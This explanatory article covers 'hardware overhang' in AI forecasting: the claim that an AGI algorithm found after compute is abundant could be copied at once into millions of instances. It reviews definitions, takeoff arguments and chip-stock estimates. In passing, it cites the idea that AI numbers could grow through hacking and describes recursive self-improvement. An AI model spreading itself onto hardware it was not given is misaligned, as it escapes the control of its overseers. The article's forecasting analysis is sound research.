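# Hardware overhang: what happens if the algorithm for general AI is found after computing power has become abundant

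## What hardware overhang means

In artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting, a hardware overhang is a situation in which the world has enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems before anyone knows how to write the software for one. The main concern is speed. If the software comes last, nobody has to wait for factories to make chips, and the world could go from having no such systems to having a great many in the time it takes to copy files and rent machines.

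Suppose a small research group finds a new way for machines to learn, and the resulting program can do the work of a capable engineer. If one instance of the program needs ten modern AI chips to work at a human pace, a data centre with 20,000 of those chips could run 2,000 artificial engineers. Large data centres exist in many countries, so whoever held the program could have the workforce of a big company within weeks, without ordering new chips. If one instance instead needed all 20,000 chips, the same discovery would at first produce only one artificial engineer, with an enormous electricity cost. Others would follow only as chips became cheaper or as programmers found ways to run the program on fewer of them.

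### Basic terms

"Compute" is the usual word for computing power. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. A job's size is measured in FLOP, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip designed for AI, does about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Since there are many kinds of AI chip, analysts often convert their computing power into "H100-equivalents".

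Developers use compute to train a system and then to run it. Training is the one-time computation in which the system learns, for instance by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well. Running, which engineers also call inference, means using the trained system to do work. A copy is one instance of a trained system working at a stated speed. The definition includes speed because the same chips can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones.

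Training a modern system takes far more hardware than running it. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, the pseudonymous writer devrandom (2024) worked through the case of Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion internal numbers, which Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 H100 chips. One H100 can run the model at roughly 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At 40 tokens per second for each copy, one chip can run 50 copies, and the training cluster could run about 1.2 million. Devrandom assumed that the ratio of training compute to running compute would be the same for a much more capable system. One reader replied that it would probably grow, since developers train bigger models on more data. If a model has three times as many internal numbers and is trained on three times as much text, training it takes about nine times as much compute, while running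 it takes only three times as much.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A paradigm is a family of AI methods with a common core. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, are one paradigm, and brain emulation, which means reproducing a particular brain in software, would be another. A paradigm is hardware-limited when its next advance requires more or cheaper compute, and software-limited when the compute is already available but the next advance requires a new idea.

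Takeoff, which may be fast or slow, is the period in which AI's effects go from modest to far-reaching. Writers differ on when it begins. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI counted it from the first AGI and thought a slow takeoff was more likely if AGI came soon, because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

### The definition and its alternative

*Hardware overhang* (2018), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, gives the clearest definition. An overhang exists when "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists" by the time somebody develops the software. If the owners of that hardware then turn it over to AI, many more systems will probably follow the first powerful one almost at once, which could amplify the effect of its arrival. In the alternative AI Impacts described, the software comes before the hardware to run it is cheap,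 so the first powerful AI is very expensive and therefore stays rare.

A single division separates the two cases:

N = H / h

H is the compute, in FLOP/s, that owners could devote to the new program, h is the compute one copy needs to work at human speed, and N = H/h is the number of copies they could run at that speed. There is a hardware overhang if N is large on the day the program first works, but not if N is close to one. Reducing h to a tenth raises N as much as a tenfold increase in chips would.

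The value of h depends on a program that nobody has written yet. People sometimes use "overhang" to mean just that the hardware for human-level AI already exists. That claim is nearly meaningless without specifying the algorithm, since a good enough one might need only modest hardware and no amount would be enough for a bad enough one. The AI Impacts definition avoids this problem by measuring how much hardware exists when some particular software arrives. But nobody can calculate the size of an overhang from a count of chips alone, because every estimate also includes a guess about h, and the guesses range widely.

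H includes hardware that is already in use, because AI Impacts wrote of hardware that people can divert to AI. Very little AI hardware is idle in 2026. Newman (2026), in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, reported that demand now takes up all available AI chips, old and new, and that rental prices for four-year-old H100s had begun to rise sharply. But a chip that answers customers' questions today can run another program tomorrow if that is worth more to whoever is paying for the chip.

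The discoverer of the algorithm would not own most of those chips either. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, the five AI developers with the most resources probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The other chips would have to change owners, or at least be switched to running the new AI. Salamon and Bostrom (2011) wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion* that if this happens through the market, the number of AIs grows until one more would earn less than its computation costs. They added that the number might also grow by other means, such as hacking.

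The definition applies whatever the reason for the abundant hardware, and there are two quite different explanations for how it could come about. In the older one, chips improve independently of progress on the algorithm. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) imagine that computing power keeps doubling under Moore's law, the long-running trend towards denser and cheaper chips, while the algorithms for general intelligence prove extremely hard to find. When somebody finally finds them, cheap computing is everywhere, and AIs soon outnumber humans.

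In the other account, the overhang comes from training. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), covers the case in which building an AI takes much more compute than running one. The developer must assemble an enormous cluster to train the system, and can use that cluster to run it once training ends. This is how the million copies in devrandom's calculation arise.

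Both cases fit the definition, but they would look different beforehand. A surplus of computing power left over from training follows a long, expensive build-up that anyone can watch, and the developer already controls the machines. A late algorithm could come from a group with very few machines, after years of little apparent progress.

Spare compute can run faster or larger versions of an AI, as well as more copies. In *Why early singularities are softer*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2010) summarised a talk in which he and Carl Shulman argued that a breakthrough held up by software would bring a sharper change than an early one. He used "hardware overhang" for the ability to run many copies, or fast or big versions, immediately after the first success. If a copy at ten times human speed needs ten times the compute, a cluster that could run a thousand copies at human speed can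 run a hundred of the faster ones.

### Other things people mean by "overhang"

The word's meaning has changed considerably since 2010, and much of the recent discussion concerns training. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post by Zach Stein-Perlman, defines an overhang as the extent to which leading AI companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, mainly by scaling up their training runs. Stein-Perlman proposed measuring it in factors of ten of training compute. If the largest run so far used 10^26 FLOP and a company could immediately do one of 10^28 FLOP, the overhang is two factors of ten.

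This usage reflects a worry about policy. If a government caps training runs, or the whole field pauses, chipmakers may keep improving their chips. When the restriction ends, developers might then jump to a scale they would otherwise have reached gradually. Whether technologies do catch up this way after a pause is partly a historical question. This definition doesn't involve a missing algorithm, because developers already know what they would do with the compute and are only waiting for permission to use it.

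In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), Andy Jones uses "overhang" differently, to mean a period in which people could already build transformative AI (AI with very large effects on society) but don't, because no one has realised that it is possible. Jones wrote soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model whose training had cost an estimated $5 million in compute. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were together spending something like $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so they could easily afford a training run a hundred times larger. On Jones's account, the method was also public, and the companies only had to believe that a bigger model would be worth having.

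Some people use "computing overhang" to mean how much more the same chips could do with algorithms more efficient than today's. This is close to the AI Impacts meaning but not equivalent to it. An algorithm might learn much more from each unit of training compute and still need as much compute to run as its predecessor. In that case h doesn't change, and the same chips run the same number of copies, though each may be more capable.

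People have since used the term more loosely. Newman applied it to everything already in place when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, including chip factories that could switch to new designs, huge stores of digital text, and office work that people did on computers. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) introduced a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. This concerns the slow adoption of existing AI rather than a missing algorithm.

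The differences matter because the same fact can shrink one kind of overhang and enlarge another. When AI companies buy every chip they can get and use them in ever larger training runs, they have less room to scale up suddenly, so the overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense gets smaller. But they also have more hardware to run copies of a powerful system as soon as it is finished, so the overhang in the AI Impacts sense gets bigger. A claim that heavy spending has "used up the overhang" can be right or wrong depending on which sense the speaker means. From here on, "hardware overhang" is used in the AI Impacts sense, meaning that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does.

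### Copying and self-improvement

The early literature lists hardware overhang and recursive self-improvement separately, though discussions often mix the two. In recursive self-improvement, an AI becomes good enough at designing AI to improve itself, then uses each improvement to make the next. Salamon and Bostrom listed four reasons to expect a rapid transition after the first human-level AI, with "software can be copied" and recursive self-improvement as separate entries. Muehlhauser and Bostrom likewise named computing overhang and recursive self-improvement as two factors, each of which could make the transition sudden.

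The effect of an overhang comes from copying the program, which requires no further discoveries. Each copy of the artificial engineer is exactly as good as the first. Self-improvement, by contrast, changes the program itself, and it could happen without new hardware. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research group Forethought considered a world in which AI can fully automate AI research while the stock of hardware stays constant, and found it plausible that progress in software alone would make AI advance faster and faster.

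Someone can accept the idea of a hardware overhang while doubting that an AI will greatly improve itself, or the reverse. A sceptic may think that AI research gets harder so quickly that no system will improve itself very far, but running a million copies would still be possible. A single AI that fills an entire data centre might work on its own code even though there is no spare hardware for a second copy.

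In practice, copying and self-improvement could each lead to the other. The AIs in a large population are all potential AI researchers, which is how Salamon and Bostrom reasoned from copying to a cascade of self-improvement. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes the reverse order. An AI that takes up a significant fraction of the world's computing power finds better algorithms and chip designs, and soon there is enough computing power to run a thousand smarter AIs. In terms of the division above, the AI lowers h, and in time raises H, which creates an overhang where there was none.

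People disagree about how much copying alone would achieve. devrandom expected a million copies to work together as a "collective superintelligence", a group far more capable than any of its members, partly because every copy can take on the same update at once. Several readers doubted this. One objected that identical copies may share the same blind spots, while a group of humans gains a good deal from its members being different. Another expected such a group to resemble a human organisation, which can do much more work than one person but is not much cleverer than its individual members.

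## Why an algorithm found late would meet spare hardware

The case for expecting an overhang began as a criticism of an older forecast. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, traced that forecast to the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. All three had argued, roughly, that exponential improvement in computer hardware would make processing power beyond that of a human brain cheap within several decades. People would then probably write the software for human-level AI within another two decades, so such AI should exist before 2060.

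Sandberg called this the "hardware argument" in *Why early singularities are softer*, his summary of their talk, and added that human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion through recursive self-improvement. He gave looser dates there, with cheap human-level processors by about 2040, human-level AI within 30 years of that, and the explosion by 2070. Nick Bostrom had reasoned similarly in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He estimated the brain's processing power, asked when computers would match it, considered how neuroscience might supply the software, and made a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of this century.

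Sandberg found the hardware premise quite plausible and the intelligence explosion moderately so. Critics such as the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher David Chalmers had mostly attacked the step in between, from cheap hardware to working software. Someone could own a fast enough computer and still not know what program to run on it.

Shulman and Sandberg examined how far improvements in hardware had advanced AI, and in many fields they found only a weak link. Faster machines had clearly helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often brought bigger gains. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had improved far less. They were writing in 2010, just before neural networks began to gain a great deal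 from faster chips, so this part of their evidence is now dated.

### The serial bottleneck

Sandberg blamed the slow progress on a serial bottleneck, meaning that some steps in research can't begin until others have finished. AI needs new algorithms, and the insights behind them are rare. Researchers also have to design an experiment, build it and wait for the result before they know what to try next. Sandberg guessed that 10,000 people working on a problem for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working on it for ten, although both groups would put in 10,000 years of work.

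Suppose the missing algorithm depends on ten discoveries, each of which makes sense only after the one before, and each takes a year to test. One good laboratory would need ten years. A hundred laboratories might waste less time on wrong ideas, but none could design the tenth experiment until somebody had the result of the ninth. Progress would be slow, intermittent and hard to predict from outside. A working program might appear without much warning after decades of disappointing ones.

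Salamon (2011) wrote that most AI researchers at the time suspected software was the bottleneck. Shulman and Sandberg worked out what this view implied about speed.

### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

How sharp the change is depends on the amount of hardware in the world when the first human-level AI works.

If hardware is the constraint, researchers already know more or less what to build, and they build it as soon as they have enough computing power. The first AI then fills the largest machine available to them. Sandberg's examples were the future equivalents of Sequoia, a US government supercomputer, and of Google's servers. Little computing power is left for a second copy, so the number of AIs can grow only as fast as the supply of hardware.

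If software is the constraint, hardware keeps improving after it is good enough for general AI, so an overhang has built up by the time someone has the last insight. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect AI early, with growth at first no faster than Moore's law, while pessimists should expect it late and "very sharp". The pessimists would therefore have more reason to fear a sudden arrival.

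Sandberg thought the sharp case was the dangerous one because most societies would be unprepared, developers would have little time to make the AIs safe, and whoever got there first would have a large advantage and good reason to cut corners. He suggested building institutions in advance, or even slowing Moore's law, but doubted that anyone would do much about an event that looked unlikely until it happened. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom later came to a similar view, judging faster hardware to be bad on balance from an "impersonal perspective", which counts possible future people as well as those alive now.

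The claim that an algorithm found early would leave little spare hardware fits modern systems badly, because it assumes that the first AI would need its builders' whole machine to run. Training now needs much more hardware than running, so even a developer who builds AI as soon as it is affordable may have enough hardware to run many copies. The claim that an algorithm found late would meet spare hardware doesn't depend on that assumption.

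The argument for a late algorithm has its own difficulty, because the serial bottleneck would apply to artificial researchers too. If 10,000 people can't do in one year what 1,000 people do in ten, then 10,000 copies working at human speed can't either. Faster AIs would help more than additional copies, because each would finish its thinking sooner. Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagined digital minds running thousands or millions of times faster than human ones. But even these would have to wait for experiments. The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar objection to fast takeoff, arguing that slower processes would soon hold up faster thought. A late algorithm could therefore suddenly increase the amount of work AIs do without increasing the pace of AI research as abruptly.

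### Bostrom's version

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made the overhang one part of a broader account of how quickly AI might improve after it reaches human level. The researcher Katja Grace summarised the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes for an online reading group on the book. Bostrom's model is a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

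Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When recalcitrance is high, a lot of effort produces small gains.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low for several reasons. If only one key insight is missing and everything else is ready, finding it could produce a large gain for little further effort. A project might then grow by factors of ten just by buying more hardware. The AI could also quickly read the internet and learn from what humans have already written, which amounts to a content overhang. Meanwhile, optimization power would rise, first because success attracts money and people, and later because the AI does much of the work itself.

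He called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. His argument depends less on hardware than Shulman and Sandberg's does. One participant in the reading group pointed out that spare hardware can be used up only once. Using it could greatly increase the number or speed of AIs, but continued rapid growth would have to come from something else.

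### How many copies a delay buys

The number of copies, N, is again H/h, the available compute divided by what one copy needs. Let t0 be the year in which the two are equal, so that the hardware could run exactly one copy if the program existed. If H grows by a factor g every year and somebody finds the program in year t, then

N = g^(t - t0)

If hardware doubles every two years, g is about 1.41. If the program is found 20 years after t0, the hardware has doubled ten times and can run 2^10, or 1,024, copies. If it is found in year t0, the hardware can run one copy at first, two after two years and 1,024 after twenty. A program found four years before t0 would run at a quarter of human speed.

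The late world never has more AIs than the early one. In year t0 + 20 both can run 1,024 copies, unless the AIs in the early world have sped up chipmaking. But people in the early world have had twenty years to get used to AIs, with the number of copies doubling every two years, while people in the late world go from none to a thousand as fast as the owners can load the program.

AI hardware has recently grown much faster than this. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Jason Li of the research group Epoch AI estimated that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in the latest year. At that rate, a five-year delay gives about 120 copies (2.6^5), and a delay of just over seven years gives 1,000.

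The figure is lower than some other published estimates. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gave average growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022, which would make the five-year overhang about 390 copies. But growth has slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the amount of compute added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the total stock tripled in 2025. If additions keep growing by 2.5 times a year and no chips are retired, the stock will grow by a factor of about 2.7 in 2026 and 2.6 in 2027, and the yearly factor will then approach 2.5.

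Counting arithmetic operations may also miss part of the growth. Li's figure of 4.6-fold growth a year measures the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. Newer chips have improved more at that work than in raw speed. If a new program benefited in the same way, five years of such growth would give about 2,060 copies.

These calculations depend heavily on t0, which nobody knows because nobody knows h. If one copy needs 1,000 times more compute than expected, t0 moves 20 years later if hardware doubles every two years, or about seven years later if it grows 2.6-fold a year. t0 also depends on whose hardware H counts. A project that controls 1% of the world's hardware reaches its own t0 about 13 years after the world does at the slower growth rate, and almost five years after at the faster rate.

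The two growth rates also depend on different sources of demand. Under the older form of Moore's law, chips improved because people wanted them for all sorts of purposes, so a lack of progress in AI would hardly have slowed them. The recent rate includes a huge rise in spending on AI chips, which companies buy because present AI is useful. If existing methods stopped improving and customers lost interest, H would probably grow more slowly while the algorithm was still missing. Growth of 2.6 times a year through a five-year delay is plausible if current AI remains worth buying but falls short of AGI. Over twenty years, the same rate would give nearly 200 million copies, but that figure is not a forecast.

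### Whether the discovery waits for hardware

The formula treats the date t as independent of H, which is the weakest premise in the argument. If more compute makes the algorithm easier to find, discovery comes sooner after t0, and less spare hardware builds up.

Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, listed several ways in which hardware and software progress affect each other. Faster machines let the same algorithm perform better, for example by making larger neural networks practical. They also let researchers run more experiments, and more kinds of experiment, in a given time, which can speed up the search for good algorithms.

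A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that at t0 the remaining research would take 20 years if its pace never changed. Let the pace be proportional to H^a, where a = 0 means that hardware makes no difference. Adding up the work done after t0 until it reaches the required total gives a delay of

D = ln(1 + 20 × a × ln g) / (a × ln g)

years when a is above zero. With hardware doubling every two years, the results are:

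| Pace of research with ten times the hardware | Delay after t0 | Copies at discovery |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unchanged (a = 0) | 20 years | 1,024 |
| 1.26 times as fast (a = 0.1) | 15.2 years | 194 |
| 1.78 times as fast (a = 0.25) | 11.6 years | 56 |
| 3.16 times as fast (a = 0.5) | 8.6 years | 20 |

The number of copies depends exponentially on the delay, so even a modest effect of hardware on research speed removes most of the overhang. If ten times the hardware speeds up research by only a quarter, the delay shortens by about five years and the number of copies falls to a fifth.

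The serial bottleneck is the best defence of the premise, though a partial one. Faster chips shorten the wait for a result, but not the time people spend thinking of the experiment or working out what went wrong. Suppose waiting for computers takes up a third of the 20 years. Infinitely fast machines would then cut the delay to a little over 13 years, which still leaves about 100 copies. But this assumes that researchers run the same experiments as before. With more compute they can run experiments that were impossible earlier, and some may reveal ideas that researchers would never have reached by thinking about smaller experiments.

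There can be an overhang even if the discovery itself requires a lot of compute. Suppose researchers can't find the algorithm until they have enough hardware to run 100 full-scale experiments at once, each needing as much compute as running one copy of the finished program. H is then 100 times h at the time of discovery, so the same machines can immediately run 100 copies. Faster hardware growth makes the discovery happen sooner but leaves the number of copies at 100. The overhang disappears only if the search needs little more compute than running the finished program.

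Participants in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* raised a different objection. Hardware can to some extent make up for poor software, so a project that could cheaply buy more hardware would already have done so. One participant found it surprising that such an easy improvement would still be "sitting untouched" when an AI reached human level. On this view, the first human-level program would use hardware inefficiently. Its h would be close to all the hardware the project could afford, and people would see this program before an efficient version arrived.

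Another participant replied that the right algorithm might be so unlike existing methods that it doesn't work at all until it is complete. Extra hardware couldn't make up for the missing parts, so it would accumulate. The same participant acknowledged that this reply makes the algorithm the source of the abruptness, and so needs an explanation of why the algorithm would arrive abruptly. The objection is also weaker for a small group, which may have been using very little of the world's hardware before its discovery. A government project on the scale of the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb would have had much less additional hardware left to gain.

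Both objections weaken the independence premise but don't refute it. A field can have vast amounts of compute and still lack an idea if the experiments that compute makes possible don't lead to it. But a forecaster who assumes a long delay needs some reason to think general AI depends on such an idea. Rapid hardware growth isn't reason enough, since it might also bring the discovery forward.

### Whether a late arrival could be smooth

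Sandberg ended by remarking that a late but smooth arrival "looks like it is hard to coherently argue for". Anyone who expects AI to take a long time because the software is difficult seems committed to expecting plentiful hardware when it arrives.

The remark holds only if "late" means long after t0. An AI that arrives in 2070 is late by the calendar, but if one copy needs so much compute that t0 is also 2070, it arrives just as hardware becomes able to run it. Someone who believes that the software is very hard to develop and that the resulting program will be enormous would expect a late arrival and, at first, very few copies.

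Hardware progress might also slow sharply. With growth of 5% a year, a 20-year delay multiplies the number of copies by only 2.7. Sandberg said he was amazed at how optimistic the semiconductor industry's plans were, and a long software delay gives those plans more time to fail. Investors could lose patience, or chipmakers could reach physical limits that are still some way off.

A third possibility is that hardware keeps growing and steadily speeds up research. In the table's last row, the work is still hard enough to need more than eight years after t0, but when the algorithm is found there is only enough hardware to run 20 copies. That is still an overhang, though a much milder one than having hardware for a thousand copies.

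These positions are all coherent, but each needs an extra assumption about the size of the program, the growth of hardware or the way research works. Sandberg called the argument general and "maybe not too deep". Without one of those assumptions, difficulty in finding the algorithm makes a sharp arrival more likely, so a forecaster who expects both a long wait for the software and a gentle start has to say which assumption they are relying on.

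## How many copies existing chips could run

Analysts know how much AI hardware exists to within a factor of about two, but the estimates below of how much compute one copy of a human-level program would need differ by a factor of 30,000. Almost all the uncertainty in the number of copies, N = H/h, therefore comes from h, the compute needed per copy.

A forecaster can work around this by assuming that the program needs about as much compute as a human brain. Alternatively, the forecaster can assume that it resembles a present-day language model and calculate how many copies could run on the machines that trained it.

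### The stock of AI chips

By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Buyers need time to install them, so about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of the year if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI probably used more than any other developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates its total at 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

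Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database expresses each chip's speed as a multiple of an H100's, based on 8-bit operations per second. At the H100's 16-bit speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, the world's running chips had a combined peak speed of about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s, and OpenAI's had about 1.7 × 10^21. Counting 8-bit operations instead would roughly double both figures.

The stock has grown since then, and if it grows 2.7-fold in 2026, as the recent trend in chip sales implies, it will reach about 43 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that the largest sites had a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27% of deployed AI compute. That implies 44 million worldwide, but the 12 million includes sites still under construction, so the agreement with the 43 million projection may be partly luck. The counts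 below use December 2025 figures, which exist for both the world and OpenAI. The world counts for the end of 2026 should be about 2.7 times as large.

### Counting from the human brain

One method in Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, is to count the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and an electrical pulse passes through each of them 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce what a synapse does with each signal, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The middle of the range, on a logarithmic scale, is 10^15 FLOP/s, which one H100 can perform.

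In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes started from Carlsmith's method and argued for a lower figure. Byrnes thought 10^14 synapses was a much better guess than 10^15, 0.1 pulses a second was better than 1, and one FLOP per signal was enough. Those choices alone bring the total down to about 10^13 FLOP/s.

Byrnes also argued that nobody would need to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which is orders of magnitude faster than simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. In a later update he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. PCs running at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough in the 1990s, but in 2011 a programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster than the console. Byrnes guessed that a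 program using the brain's methods without copying its cells might reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 100, and said he was offering no justification for the number.

On this reasoning, 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, does 8.3 × 10^13. Byrnes was 75% confident that one PC with this card could run an AI at human speed with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann.

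General AI might need much less computation than the human brain, or much more. Byrnes quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who pointed out that a program using much less computation than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any human. People didn't evolve to do science either, so a program built for science might also need much less computation than a human brain. Others expect the opposite, because evolution had a very long time to tune the brain and programmers will struggle to match it. Byrnes mostly rejected that view, but his main worry was a related one, that researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with brute force.

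Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a much higher figure. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasts was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for an AI on a par with humans, five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes noted that their test was much easier to pass than his von Neumann standard. He suspected that they were imagining a much larger language model, with no important new ideas. If so, their figure is less relevant to a late algorithm, which by assumption contains a new idea.

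Dividing the installed compute by each of these values gives the following counts:

| Compute for one copy at human speed | Copies on all running AI chips | Copies on OpenAI's chips |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10^13 FLOP/s (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 1.6 billion | 170 million |
| 10^14 FLOP/s (Byrnes) | 160 million | 17 million |
| 10^15 FLOP/s (middle of Carlsmith's range) | 16 million | 1.7 million |
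| 10^17 FLOP/s (top of Carlsmith's range) | 160,000 | 17,000 |
| 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s (Metaculus median) | 53,000 | 5,800 |

If each copy needs computing power at the low end of the range, existing chips could run one artificial worker for every five people on Earth. At the high end, they could run only about as many as a town has people. A copy can also run 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee works, so 16 million copies would work as many hours as about 67 million full-time employees.

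Even the last row shows an overhang, since one company could run thousands of copies. If Byrnes is right, the overhang is already enormous. He concluded that the usual argument for finding the algorithm sooner, before more chips accumulate, is very weak because it has long been too late to prevent an overhang. Byrnes also cited sales of 130,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards, mostly to individuals. At 10^14 FLOP/s for each copy, those cards could run about 108,000 copies outside any data centre.

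But most of these figures are for a mature program. The Metaculus question allows five years of improvement after the first demonstration, and Byrnes assumed about three years of work on the algorithm after it became widely known. The number of copies on the first day could be much lower. If the first working version needed 1,000 times as much computing power as the Metaculus median, OpenAI's chips could run about six copies and all the world's chips could run about 53.

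The discoverer's hardware would be a better guide to the size of the overhang than any estimate from neuroscience, because it limits how much computing power the first copy can need. Byrnes thought a start-up or university group might well find the algorithm, because people do far more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones. If such a group ran one copy at human speed on 100 H100s, the world's 16 million H100-equivalents could run at least 160,000 copies, however much computation the brain does. A company that needed 500,000 H100s for its first copy would leave enough chips in the rest of the world for only 31 more.

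### Counting from a training run

The second method needs no estimate of h. It compares the cost of training a language model with the cost of running it.

P is the number of active parameters, the internal numbers that a model uses for any one token. (Engineers usually call this N, but here N is the number of copies.) When the model runs, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so each token takes 2P FLOP. Training repeats this calculation, then works backwards through the model to find how to adjust each parameter. The backward step requires about twice as much computation as the forward one, which brings the total to 6P FLOP per token, or 6PD FLOP for D tokens.

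If the cluster finishes the training in T seconds, its speed is

H = 6PD / T

One copy working at s tokens a second needs

h = 2Ps

Dividing the first by the second gives

N = 3D / (Ts)

The size of the model cancels out because the compute needed to train it and the compute needed to run each copy are both proportional to its size. This makes the formula useful for an AI that doesn't exist yet, provided that the AI learns and runs roughly as language models do.

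If a model is trained on 30 trillion tokens (D = 3 × 10^13) in 100 days (T = 8.64 million seconds), the cluster processes about 3.5 million tokens a second during training. Running the finished model takes a third as much computation per token, so the same chips could run it at 10.4 million tokens a second. That is enough for about a million copies at 10 tokens a second each, about three times the speed of ordinary speech, or about 100,000 copies at 100 tokens a second each.

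The formula assumes that chips reach the same fraction of their peak speed when running a model as when training one. It also assumes short contexts, where the context is the text a model takes into account as it writes. It counts tokens rather than finished work, and a model that reasons at length before each answer needs more tokens for the same job.

A large developer also has chips outside its training cluster. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and that experiments, rather than final training runs, used most of its research compute in 2024. If the final training run used a tenth of a company's chips, all of its chips together could run ten million copies at 10 tokens a second each.

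### A program that learns as fast as a person

The cluster can run a million copies once training ends because language models need so much text to learn from. A person reading 10 tokens a second would take about 95,000 years to read 30 trillion tokens, while the cluster processes them in 100 days.

The surplus would be much smaller if the program could learn from as little experience as a human does. Suppose it needs 30 years of experience and, like a brain, uses about as much compute when learning as when working. To fit the 30 years into two weeks, its developer has to run it at about 780 times human speed. After training, the same cluster can run only about 780 copies at human speed.

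At Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP/s for each copy, that cluster would have about 78 H100s. At 10^15 it would have 780, still a tiny fraction of OpenAI's fleet. Almost all of the overhang would then be in everyone else's chips, which could run 160 million copies at 10^14 FLOP/s each or 16 million at 10^15. The developer would have trained the AI on hardware that many universities could afford, but would need other people's machines, or a lot of money, to run it in large numbers.

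Byrnes made the same comparison in terms of years of work. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of that engineer's work. For the language model above, the ratio is about 290,000. Byrnes had no firm explanation for the gap. An algorithm that learns much more efficiently reduces the number of copies its own training cluster can run, but it also lets many more people train a model.

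### More copies or faster copies

In theory, the owner of the cluster in the language-model example could run 10,000 copies at 1,000 tokens a second instead of a million copies at 10. The faster copies would suit work in which each step depends on the last.

In practice, the rate of this exchange isn't constant. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes the same time however many copies are running. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a language model that anyone can download. It has a trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576,000 gigabytes a second, so reading them all once takes 0.87 milliseconds. Copies that run side by side can share each reading.

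In Epoch AI's equations for this rack, which assume ideal conditions, the limit on speed changes at about 870 copies, each writing about 770 tokens a second. Above that number, compute is the limit, so doubling the number of copies halves the speed of each, as the simple formula implies. Below it, the limit is reading from memory, so cutting the number from 870 to 100 raises the speed of each copy by only about 40%, to 1,090 tokens a second, and reduces the rack's total output by 84%.

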